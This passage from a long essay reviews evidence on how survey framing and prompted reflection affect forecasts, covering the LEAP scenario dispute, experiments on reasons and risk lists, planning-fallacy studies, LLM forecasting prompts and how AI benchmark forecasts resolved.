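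Waiting for the outcome won't tell us which set of answers was better. If humanity survives until 2100, a 5% forecast of extinction will have a Brier score of 0.0025 and a forecast of one in 15 million will score nearly zero, but if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be able to score either. Karger gets around this by using rare events whose frequency is known. During the interview, he asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then changed this to one in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The right answer is around one in 50,000. The lightning figure raised the estimate even though it was itself very small. Karger adds that nobody knows whether such examples would make estimates more accurate on average.

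Confusion about small probabilities should matter much less for the dates in a timing survey, since the headline date is the one by which respondents see a 50% chance. It could still affect the probabilities they give for early dates. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for full automation of labor (FAOL) within ten years was 0%, which doesn't show whether respondents meant one in fifty or one in a million.

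### Scenarios that set the range

Descriptions can supply a reference point too. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. One of its 2025 questions included long descriptions of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress. This is closer to a question about timing than to one about risk, because it asks how far AI will have come by a fixed date.

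In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can also plan and book a family vacation and make a three-minute song that listeners judge as good as one from a major record label. Household robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people. The list had no scenario with less progress and no "none of the above" option.

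The dispute began in November 2025 with *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025). Bouchard thought the survey's slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence, and that offering it as the minimum could anchor respondents to fast progress. A commenter wrote that calling this scenario slow was "inevitably priming people to think about current capabilities in a certain way".

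Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that the question asked which scenario *best* matched reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Murphy trusted the panelists to understand this and added that other questions in the survey allowed for a wider range of outcomes. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that the answers showed no sign of a problem. On average, the experts gave only 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress. Tereick reasoned that if most of them had shared Bouchard's view of the slow scenario, they would surely have given it more.

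Bouchard answered that a high figure for slow progress could also have been taken as proof that the panelists had seen past the framing, so no result would count against the question. That seems right. Tereick's figures suggest that few panelists considered even the slow scenario wildly ambitious, but all of them had just read it under the heading "slow", and, as in the 2012–2013 poll, there was no control group. Murphy's point about "best matching" shows that a respondent who expected very little progress had an answer available, but not that reading three scenarios left the respondent's expectations unchanged. As with a fault tree, respondents may assume that a list of futures from knowledgeable researchers covers what is reasonable.

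People interpreted the detailed descriptions differently. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. Tereick thought most of those capabilities were close to what AI could already do in 2025, and Murphy reported that some people believed the scenario had already happened. Survey designers therefore can't assume that describing a milestone in more detail will make respondents interpret it the same way.

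Even if the slow scenario proves too ambitious, it may not have influenced the answers. To test this, the institute could give a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI stays about as capable as it was in 2025. If that half gave *rapid* progress a much smaller share, the original three scenarios had probably been pushing answers toward faster progress. Some drop would be likely anyway, because people tend to spread their percentages over whatever options they see. Murphy said the institute was testing for framing effects within LEAP and would publish more about them.

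A second, more damaging criticism was that the report presented the answers as probabilities of each scenario. The question had asked what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard compared this to treating a candidate's expected 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning.

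The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, worked out how far apart the two numbers can be. Take an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. To adapt titotal's example slightly, the expert also thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it if not. The share the expert should expect is:

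0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

An expert who believes 23% should therefore answer 36%. This depends on the institute scoring forecasts by squared error, which makes the average of the possible outcomes the best answer. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Hardly anyone will have done these sums in the middle of a long survey.

The respondents may well have been answering different questions. With the scenario descriptions, the question was three and a half pages long, and it didn't repeat at the end what it was asking for. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted misreading it. The report contained three different versions of the question: one in the main text, one in a footnote, and the one the panelists had seen. A long priming question could cause the same confusion, because respondents may have lost track of the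 definition by the time they finish reflecting.

The institute accepted the correction and, by early December 2025, had revised the report to state that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress best matched the rapid scenario. It changed its public announcement in the same way. It also defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Karger added that this item was one of many and that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. titotal agreed that the error did not undermine the rest of the report, and proposed asking for the probability directly, then asking a separate question that the institute could score. That design would be better, because the 23% figure measures what experts expected other experts to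 say, which is of little use to someone who wants to know how fast AI will progress.

### Changes that moved little

Other changes in wording have had hardly any effect. The extra example of AI safety research in the 2023 AI Impacts survey left researchers' priorities practically unchanged, though that question was not about dates or the size of a risk. AI Impacts also asked researchers about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in three versions. One version covered AI advances in general, one covered human inability to control AI, and one covered only the next 100 years. The median answer to each was 5% or 10%. This suggests that experts' answers about risk are fairly stable when the wording changes but the format stays the same. The medians may make them look more stable than they are, because most people choose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion, such as from 7% to 5%,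 may not change their answers.

To test how the public responds to the date in a forecast, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, each with a different timeline (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth was a control group. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their article in the *Journal of Politics*. Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, nor did they raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about unemployment than in the control group, but no more support for the policies.

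Because the experiment used several dates as well as a control group, it can separate the effect of reading about AI and job losses from the effect of the date given. Reading about the subject made people more worried, but the date made little difference. A priming question that mentions a year could likewise work by bringing the subject to mind rather than through the year itself. Comparing it only with no priming question would not reveal this.

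Most of these outcomes were attitudes, but one was close to a forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the timelines shown to respondents did not meaningfully change their estimates of when job losses would come. This is surprising because in the anchoring experiments that Klein and colleagues repeated, a number seen beforehand strongly affected people's estimates. Most people know they don't know the height of Mount Everest, so they may welcome any hint, but they may treat a date for job losses as one more opinion about the future and keep their own. A number built into the answer format is harder to disagree with in this way because nobody has presented it as a forecast.

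## Experiments that scored the effect of prompted reflection

Asking people to think before they forecast has made their answers more accurate in some experiments, less accurate in others and no different in many. What people think about seems to matter more than how hard they think. Considering reasons to doubt an answer, or the record of similar cases, has worked better than considering reasons to believe it, which adds little. The experiments used quiz questions, students' deadlines, software projects and political events, so researchers could check the answers within minutes, months or at most a few years.

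### Reasons for and against an answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked 73 paid volunteers in Oregon to answer two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten scored questions, participants chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For the next ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason. This took about three minutes and produced about three reasons per question.

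| | Without listing reasons | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and the participants did barely better than that until they listed reasons. To see where the gain came from, Koriat and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts:

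Brier score = knowledge + calibration − resolution

The knowledge part depends only on how many answers are right. Calibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the share of correct answers, and resolution measures how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Of the total gain of 0.037, about 0.017 came from calibration, 0.012 from knowledge and 0.009 from resolution (the sum differs because of rounding). Only the calibration gain was statistically significant. Listing reasons clearly made people more realistic about what they knew, but it may not have helped them find the right answer.

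Everyone in this experiment listed reasons in the second half, so the improvement could have come from practice. In a second experiment, 200 other volunteers answered half the questions normally. For the other half, they had to write down reasons after choosing each answer. One group wrote the best reason for its choice, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

| Reason written | People analyzed | Overconfidence before and after, in points | Calibration score before and after (lower is better) |
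|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 66 | 9.8, 9.4 | 0.020, 0.018 |
| Contradicting | 55 | 7.4, 5.2 | 0.015, 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7, 5.7 | 0.012, 0.006 |

Writing supporting reasons made practically no difference, presumably because people think of them anyway. Calibration improved significantly only in the group that wrote contradicting reasons. However, the score improved by the same amount, 0.006, in the group that wrote one reason of each kind, though not significantly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that supporting reasons don't help than that contradicting reasons work best on their own.

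People also found it hard to argue against their own answers. Eleven of the 66 people asked for contradicting reasons wrote only or mostly supporting ones. Koriat and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, but including them did not change the conclusion. In the first experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but had no relation to the strength of reasons for the rejected answer.

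Another group of 44 people did a task closer to answering a priming question. They wrote one reason for each alternative *before* choosing between them, and their calibration did not improve. Koriat and colleagues point out that people could have silently chosen first and then found reasons, a weakness the 2012–2013 poll shared.

In 1985, Stephen Hoch tested something closer to forecasting than a quiz, with questions whose answers did not yet exist. He asked business students to predict the results of their own job searches. Students who first wrote reasons why an outcome might not happen made more accurate predictions, at least for outcomes that were not very likely. Writing reasons in favor made no difference, as in the quiz. *Known Unknowns* (2015) likewise credits prompts to "consider the alternative" and appointing a devil's advocate in a team with better-calibrated judgments.

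Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suggest in *Categorical Confidence* that the few procedures that have reduced overconfidence may have worked simply because people could tell from them which way to move their numbers. Someone asked to argue against an answer can easily guess that the researcher thinks people are overconfident. Lowering every probability by a few points would improve the scores of a group that says 72% and is right 63% of the time, but worsen those of a group that says 60% and is right 65% of the time.

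This is a problem for a timing survey because a question about obstacles to HLMI, in either survey's sense of the term, suggests to respondents that they should give later dates. Later dates would be more accurate only if the original dates were too early, and nobody knows whether they were.

### Long lists of risks

Jørgensen, in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, found signs that listing more risks can make people more over-optimistic, even if thinking of one reason against an answer helps. He asked software developers in Ukraine, Vietnam and Poland to identify what could go wrong in a small project, then estimate how many hours the work would take and how likely it was to succeed. A random half had to name only one risk, or up to three, while the other half searched more thoroughly. In a fourth experiment, he asked Norwegian project managers how likely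 it was that next year's edition of the conference they were attending would succeed.

| Participants | Average number of risks, shorter and longer search | Median estimate of hours, shorter and longer search | Median chance of success, shorter and longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 in Ukraine | 2.5, 3.0 | 160, 150 | 80%, 80% |
| 49 in Vietnam | 1.0, 3.4 | 120, 80 | 80%, 85% |
| 50 in Poland | 1.0, 4.1 | 316, 200 | 70%, 80% |
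| 29 in Norway | 2.9, 7.9 | Not asked | 55%, 70% |

The Polish estimates can be compared with the time four companies had previously taken to build the same system from nearly the same specification, a median of about 700 hours. The developers who made the shorter search estimated less than half of that, and those who made the longer one estimated less than a third. In Norway, success for the following year's conference required at least 200 attendees, but fewer than 200 people attended the current one, so a 70% chance of success also looks too optimistic.

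None of the differences in estimated hours was statistically significant on its own. Combining the one-sided p-values from the three experiments that measured hours (by converting each to a standard score and adding them) gives about 0.06, and combining the four results for the chance of success gives about 0.02. This pattern is suggestive but needs a larger test. A longer search for risks may be worse than a short one, but the experiments don't show that people should avoid thinking about risks, because they had no group that listed none.

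Jørgensen discusses several explanations. People usually name the worst risks first, so a long list ends with minor ones, and these are freshest in mind when they estimate. In Poland, 15 of the 25 people who did the longer search rated the first risk they listed as highly severe, but only three rated the last one that way. People who run out of ideas may also conclude that little is left to worry about. A thorough search can also make people feel in control. In all three countries where Jørgensen asked developers to rate their own skill at the task, those who had searched longer rated it higher.

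He also describes an experiment by Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz in which students had to think of either three or twelve ways to fail an upcoming exam. The students who thought of twelve expected a better result and were significantly more over-optimistic about when they would finish preparing. Thinking of twelve ways to fail is harder than thinking of three, and students seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that failure was unlikely.

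These results don't contradict the quiz experiments, because the quiz participants wrote only about three reasons per question, spread over both answers, and so seldom had to resort to trivial ones. For a survey designer, asking experts for the most serious obstacle to HLMI is therefore different from asking for every obstacle they can think of.

### Component steps

Research on thinking through the steps of a task has mostly concerned how long people expect their own tasks to take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that people underestimated how long they would take to finish academic and other tasks, but did not underestimate how long other people would take. When predicting their own times, they took the inside view, focusing on the task at hand, and dismissed past delays as irrelevant.

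In *If you don't want to be late, enumerate: Unpacking reduces the planning fallacy* (2004), Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tried to correct people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take. They had people name the parts of a task, such as Christmas shopping, before estimating its length. The estimates became longer and closer to the actual times.

Later attempts have had mixed success. Huang (2021) randomly gave online workers one of two surveys, one of which made them unpack a to-do list. The workers did so, but the planning fallacy did not shrink. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reports that unpacking lengthened time estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory, meaning it came from chance events rather than a lack of knowledge. The poster does not show whether the longer estimates were more accurate. If this finding holds, unpacking might have little effect on forecast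 dates for HLMI, because much of the uncertainty there comes from what researchers don't yet know about intelligence.

Thinking about what could go wrong has worked less reliably than naming the steps. Byram found in 1997 that even after people considered the parts of a task, such as assembling a computer stand, or imagined different ways it might go, they still underestimated how long it would take. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues found in 2000 that people who described pessimistic scenarios for their own tasks then disregarded those scenarios when predicting a completion time.

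Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Johanna Peetz later got a better result with a more demanding exercise, in which participants described in detail how possible obstacles could make the task take much longer than expected. This lengthened their estimates enough to remove most of the bias. A story about a delay contains much the same information as a list of obstacles, but it makes it harder to name an obstacle and then assume it will go away.

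Two experiments with small office tasks show that a longer time estimate isn't always a better one. Participants estimated some tasks one by one and others as a group, and estimating one by one gave higher totals in both experiments.

| General tendency | Error when estimated as a group | Error when estimated one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates too high | 2% and 5% too high | 9% and 10% too high |
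| Estimates too low | 13% and 26% too low | 0% and 8% too low |

Breaking up the work shifted estimates in the same direction in both experiments, making them worse in the first and better in the second. The people making the estimates could not tell whether the shift had improved them.

The pattern was similar in professional software projects, where estimates made with a checklist were 10% too low on average, compared with 38% for estimates made without one. Unlike the office experiments, this comparison doesn't show what caused the difference, since well-managed projects may be more likely to use checklists.

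In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen had seven teams of professionals from the Norwegian branch of a large consultancy estimate two real projects whose actual hours the company knew. Each team estimated one project as a whole and the other by adding up estimates for its separate activities.

| Project | Actual hours | Average error when adding up activities | Average error when estimating the whole |
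|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,340 | 23% | 45% |
| B | 766 | 31% | 55% |

Estimating by parts was more accurate on average for both projects, but each average covers only three or four teams, and one estimate that was 109% too high accounts for much of the gap on project B. Of two earlier studies that Jørgensen cites, one found that professionals who estimated by parts were more over-optimistic, and the other found a benefit in one experiment but not in a second. Teams were overconfident with both methods. Their ranges contained the true figure 43% of the time, though on average they had put the chance at 86%.

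The recorded discussions suggest that estimating a project as a whole can succeed when a team remembers a very similar one, as the accurate teams did. They were poor at learning from less similar projects. Nobody has completed a project similar to building HLMI, which seems to favor estimating by parts. But the software teams had a standard list of activities that covered nearly all the work, and they estimated hours for each. A question about research approaches gives respondents no such list and doesn't ask for times, so they have no estimates to add up.

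### Scenarios

A scenario turns the steps into a story that ends with the event happening or not happening. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting political experts' forecasts, reported tests of scenario exercises in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had specialists work through possible futures for countries such as Canada, where one question was whether Quebec would secede. The exercises were meant to open the experts' minds, and the experts did find more futures plausible. But they also raised their probabilities for those futures, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%.

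Simple arithmetic shows why this reduces accuracy. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and an expert who can't tell which is more likely gives each a probability of one third. The Brier score, averaged over the three outcomes, is 0.22. If scenarios make each outcome seem more plausible and the expert raises all three probabilities to 50%, the score worsens to 0.25, whichever outcome occurs. Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% would restore the original score in this case, but not if one scenario had been more vivid than the others and had raised its outcome's probability more.

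Tetlock found that the most vulnerable experts were those he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and doubted grand theories. Foxes normally forecast better than experts committed to one big idea, but they were also better at imagining how almost anything might happen. This finding casts doubt on the assumption that reflection is safest for thoughtful people.

A timing question has only two outcomes, so the probabilities assigned to them are unlikely to total far more than 100%. But a priming question that asks only for a path to HLMI is more one-sided than Tetlock's exercises, which had experts consider several outcomes.

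### Similar cases and short training

Prompting people to consider past cases has worked better. In one experiment, students gave less over-optimistic completion dates for a computer assignment when they recalled how long similar assignments had taken and used this in their predictions. Recall alone may not be enough, because people are good at finding reasons why the current case is different.

The largest test of anything like this comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. Thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events, most of which resolved within a year. The team randomly assigned some of them to a training module of less than an hour, which taught them, among other things, to look for comparable cases and their base rates (how often such events happen),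 to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. In 2016 Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported that training had improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years, enough to lower a score of 0.20 to between about 0.18 and 0.19.

This is the best evidence that a brief intervention before forecasting can improve accuracy, because it combines random assignment, real forecasts, large samples and four replications. But base rates were only one part of the module, and Chang and colleagues left it to later research to find out which parts worked. Trained forecasters also applied the training to many questions over several months and could update their answers, whereas someone who gets a single priming question in a survey can apply it only once and never learns the result.

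Another experiment by Jørgensen suggests that even an unrelated question can influence how people estimate. Before estimating software projects, developers answered questions either about similarity, such as which city most resembles another, or about averages, such as the average height of some group. Those who had answered questions about similarity were much more likely to base their estimate on the most similar project instead of an average of several. Social priming experiments also used cues unrelated to the task and have replicated badly, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If it holds, asking respondents for averages of past cases might steer them toward the outside view.

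### Instructions to language models

Language models can forecast too, and an instruction placed before the question works much like a priming question. Models are also convenient to test because a researcher can ask one the same question with and without the instruction, and its first answer won't influence its second the way a person's would.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 instructions with a plain request for a probability. They put 100 yes-or-no questions to four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Claude 3.5. The questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. They included whether the social network X would declare bankruptcy and whether an airport in France would be warmer on one day than a week earlier. The models' average Brier scores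 ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. The table groups some of the instructions by what they asked the model to consider.

| Subject of the instruction | What the model had to do | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Similar cases | Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Reasons on both sides | List pros and cons | −0.009 |
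| Scenarios | Suppose the event has happened, then that it hasn't, and explain each | −0.008 |
| Scenarios | Imagine different scenarios | −0.007 |
| Parts | Break the problem up by time | −0.008 |
| Parts | Break the event into components | +0.007 |
| Evidence | Reason in a Bayesian way, updating a starting probability | +0.030 |
| Candidate answers | Propose answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

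The two instructions about base rates improved the forecasts most. Their gains were statistically significant in a simpler test that ignored differences between questions and models, but not in the main analysis, which accounted for them. Other instructions to use comparisons helped less, with considering several groups of similar cases improving the score by 0.004 and looking for analogies by 0.002. Only the last two instructions in the table had a reliable effect in the main analysis, and both made the forecasts worse.

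The Bayesian instruction also made forecasts more extreme. They were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. But this can't fully explain the worse scores, because telling the models to reason step by step also made their forecasts more extreme and slightly improved their scores. Something else about these procedures must have made the forecasts worse.

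In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising instructions and added two models trained to reason before answering, o1 and o1-mini. No combination was significantly better than the plain request after correction for the number of comparisons. Combining the two instructions about base rates improved scores by only 0.004. The one clear effect was again negative. A prompt written by superforecasters worsened scores by 0.023. It had the model state its odds, identify two or three related events that would change them, and revise.

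The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the exact figures are of historical interest. Many of the questions were also close to coin tosses, such as whether an airport would be warmer the next week, and more thought could not reveal the answer. The study provides little evidence about how AI experts would respond to the same instructions. Its main lesson for survey designers is to test instructions by scoring the answers, because most of the 37 sounded helpful and only scoring showed which ones did harm.

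### Reflection in expert-elicitation protocols

Government agencies and companies often need experts to estimate probabilities for questions with little data, such as how quickly a radioactive substance would leak from a repository. Their protocols require much more preparation than a question with tick boxes.

The Stanford Research Institute developed one of the first protocols for eliciting probabilities, known as the SRI protocol, for interviews with individual experts. The interviewer explains the purpose, looks for motives that might bias the answers, and defines the quantity precisely. In the next stage, called conditioning, the expert reviews the relevant knowledge and the interviewer tries to counter common biases. The interviewer asks for probabilities only after this stage, then checks with the expert that they reflect what the expert believes.

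Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many such interviews on energy and climate, gives similar advice in a 2014 article, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*. He recommends asking for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best estimate, so that the best estimate doesn't anchor the range. The interviewer then asks the expert to suppose that the true value fell outside the range and explain how that could have happened. This resembles the contradicting reasons in the quiz experiments but has the advantage of challenging the expert in both directions.

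SHELF, a framework from the University of Sheffield, adapts the process for groups. Experts receive training in probability and a dossier of the evidence, and give their judgments privately. They then discuss the differences and agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion.

If experts who go through one of these protocols forecast accurately, the reason could be the clear definition, the dossier, the interviewer's questions or the discussion. Even a randomized comparison between a full protocol and a plain questionnaire would measure only their combined effect. To isolate the effect of reflection, researchers would have to omit only that stage for a random half of the experts and ask questions whose answers will soon be known. The experiments on reasons and risks come closer to this design than the protocols do, but most participants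 in those experiments were students or developers making quick estimates.

The protocols are still a useful standard for judging what Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll could have achieved. A conditioning interview can last an hour or more, and the interviewer notices when an expert has misunderstood the quantity or overlooked half of the evidence. The poll's respondents had nobody to challenge them.

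### Which kind of reflection the research-approaches question resembles

The question about research approaches made respondents think of ways HLMI, as Müller and Bostrom define it, could come about. Respondents who already expected HLMI fairly soon were therefore listing support for their own view, a kind of reflection that had no effect in the quiz and job-search experiments. For skeptics, the same list contained reasons against their view, so it might have made them less certain that HLMI was far away. The experiments therefore suggest that the list, if it had any effect, changed late forecasts more than early ones.

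The question also only weakly resembles naming the parts of a task. Christmas shoppers have to buy every present on their list, so each item adds time, whereas research approaches are partly alternatives, so ticking a fifth one doesn't necessarily add work. The question also didn't ask for similar past cases, a feature shared by the more successful training and instructions.

Asking experts why their date might be wrong would be an obvious improvement, but this is harder for a date than for a quiz answer. Every reason against a quiz answer such as "ancient Rome" should lower confidence in it. A date can be too early or too late, so an expert who names 2040 needs reasons why HLMI might come much earlier and reasons why it might come much later. A question about obstacles covers only the reasons it might come later.

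Evidence from short-term questions applies only partly to forecasts of distant events. People probably search for reasons in much the same way whether the answer is ten minutes or thirty years away, so they should neglect contradicting evidence in both cases. But the direction of the error may differ. Naming steps helped in studies where people were known to underestimate how long their own tasks would take, while AI experts forecasting HLMI are mostly predicting the work of others, which people did not underestimate in the experiments by Buehler and colleagues. Distance may also change how people respond to steps. Moher's thesis on unpacking cites construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly. A list of concrete steps might then add more to a distant forecast than to a near one, or it might feel irrelevant.

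The Good Judgment Project's training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% on average. For an event that happens, improving the score of a 50% forecast by that much means raising the forecast to about 51.5% to 53%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question put a 10% chance of HLMI, in that survey's stricter sense, at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20 years, a rise of between two and three percentage points per year. The gain from training is therefore equivalent to moving the forecast by roughly one year in the right direction.

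Some trained forecasters surely moved by more than the one-year average, since changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. But one year is much smaller than the 17-year difference between the two answer formats in the same survey. If a priming question moves the median date by a decade, the scored experiments give no reason to think that most of the shift is an improvement.

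## How AI forecasts have turned out, and how to test a priming question

A priming question gives respondents perhaps a minute to reflect, whereas superforecasters and experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued for months about human extinction and other risks. Their forecasts still moved little, and AI then advanced faster than most of them had expected. AI forecasts since then have been mixed, but many have again predicted milestones too late. This makes priming harder to test, because any question that leads respondents to give earlier dates will seem to have improved their judgment.

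### Four months of argument

Grace and colleagues estimate that the 2023 AI Impacts questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something similar would arrive. Tournament participants typically spent dozens of hours on their task, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in online groups, initially with people of their own type.

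Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. The experts' median forecast of the probability of extinction caused by AI started at 12 times the superforecasters' and ended at about eight times. They argue that this lack of persuasion is easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that no outcome would embarrass them soon, than if they carefully weighed evidence about the distant future. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

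Some participants had more practical explanations. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and forgetting the details by the time feedback arrived, usually more than a week later. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex topics. A reader also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Dropout on that scale can shift a group's median even if nobody changes their mind.

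Discussion was part of the tournament for everyone, so the changes in the forecasts can't be attributed to discussion alone. On at least one question, the experts moved in the wrong direction. Their forecasts for spending on the largest AI training runs started much higher than the superforecasters' forecasts, but the experts lowered theirs after discussion, shortly before that spending rose sharply.

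By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
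| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The four mistakes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all four.

The experts were more accurate on AI, but across all the resolved questions, which also covered energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public but did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast. Surveys get this benefit from combining answers whether or not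 they prime respondents.

### Forecasts made since then

Forecasters underestimated AI before the tournament too. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that in an earlier set of forecasts for benchmarks including MATH and MMLU, the results fell in the far upper tail of what forecasters had thought possible.

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. The AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, collected predictions from 421 people, most with some professional or academic experience in the field. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results.

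| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
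| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The others erred in both directions, far too low for revenue and too high for public concern.

The revenue question also shows how information displayed with a question can affect the answer. The starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an old number for OpenAI, and the correct total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have doubled or tripled the figure they saw. Tripling gives $14.1 billion from the displayed figure and $19.2 billion from the correct one. An accurate starting figure would therefore have improved these forecasts without respondents thinking any harder, though the forecasts would still have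 been far too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Epoch AI suspects from the few dozen written explanations that some respondents forecasting Cybench thought about how hard the tasks were instead of extending existing trends. Such reasoning takes the inside view, and a question about past cases might have helped.

Half of these forecasters expected HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, by 2030. The AI Futures Project, the organization behind the *AI 2027* scenario, observes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that their success in predicting benchmark scores would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for that date. But respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. As Epoch AI explains, a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that they are a good guide to HLMI.

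The experts on the LEAP panel underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a programming benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

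A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. Five out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%, so the score is weak evidence of how good the model was. It still counts against the forecasters, because they were predicting the best recorded score. When many models attempt small sets of problems, one is likely to score well by luck, so the forecasters had reason to expect a higher number.

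In spring 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

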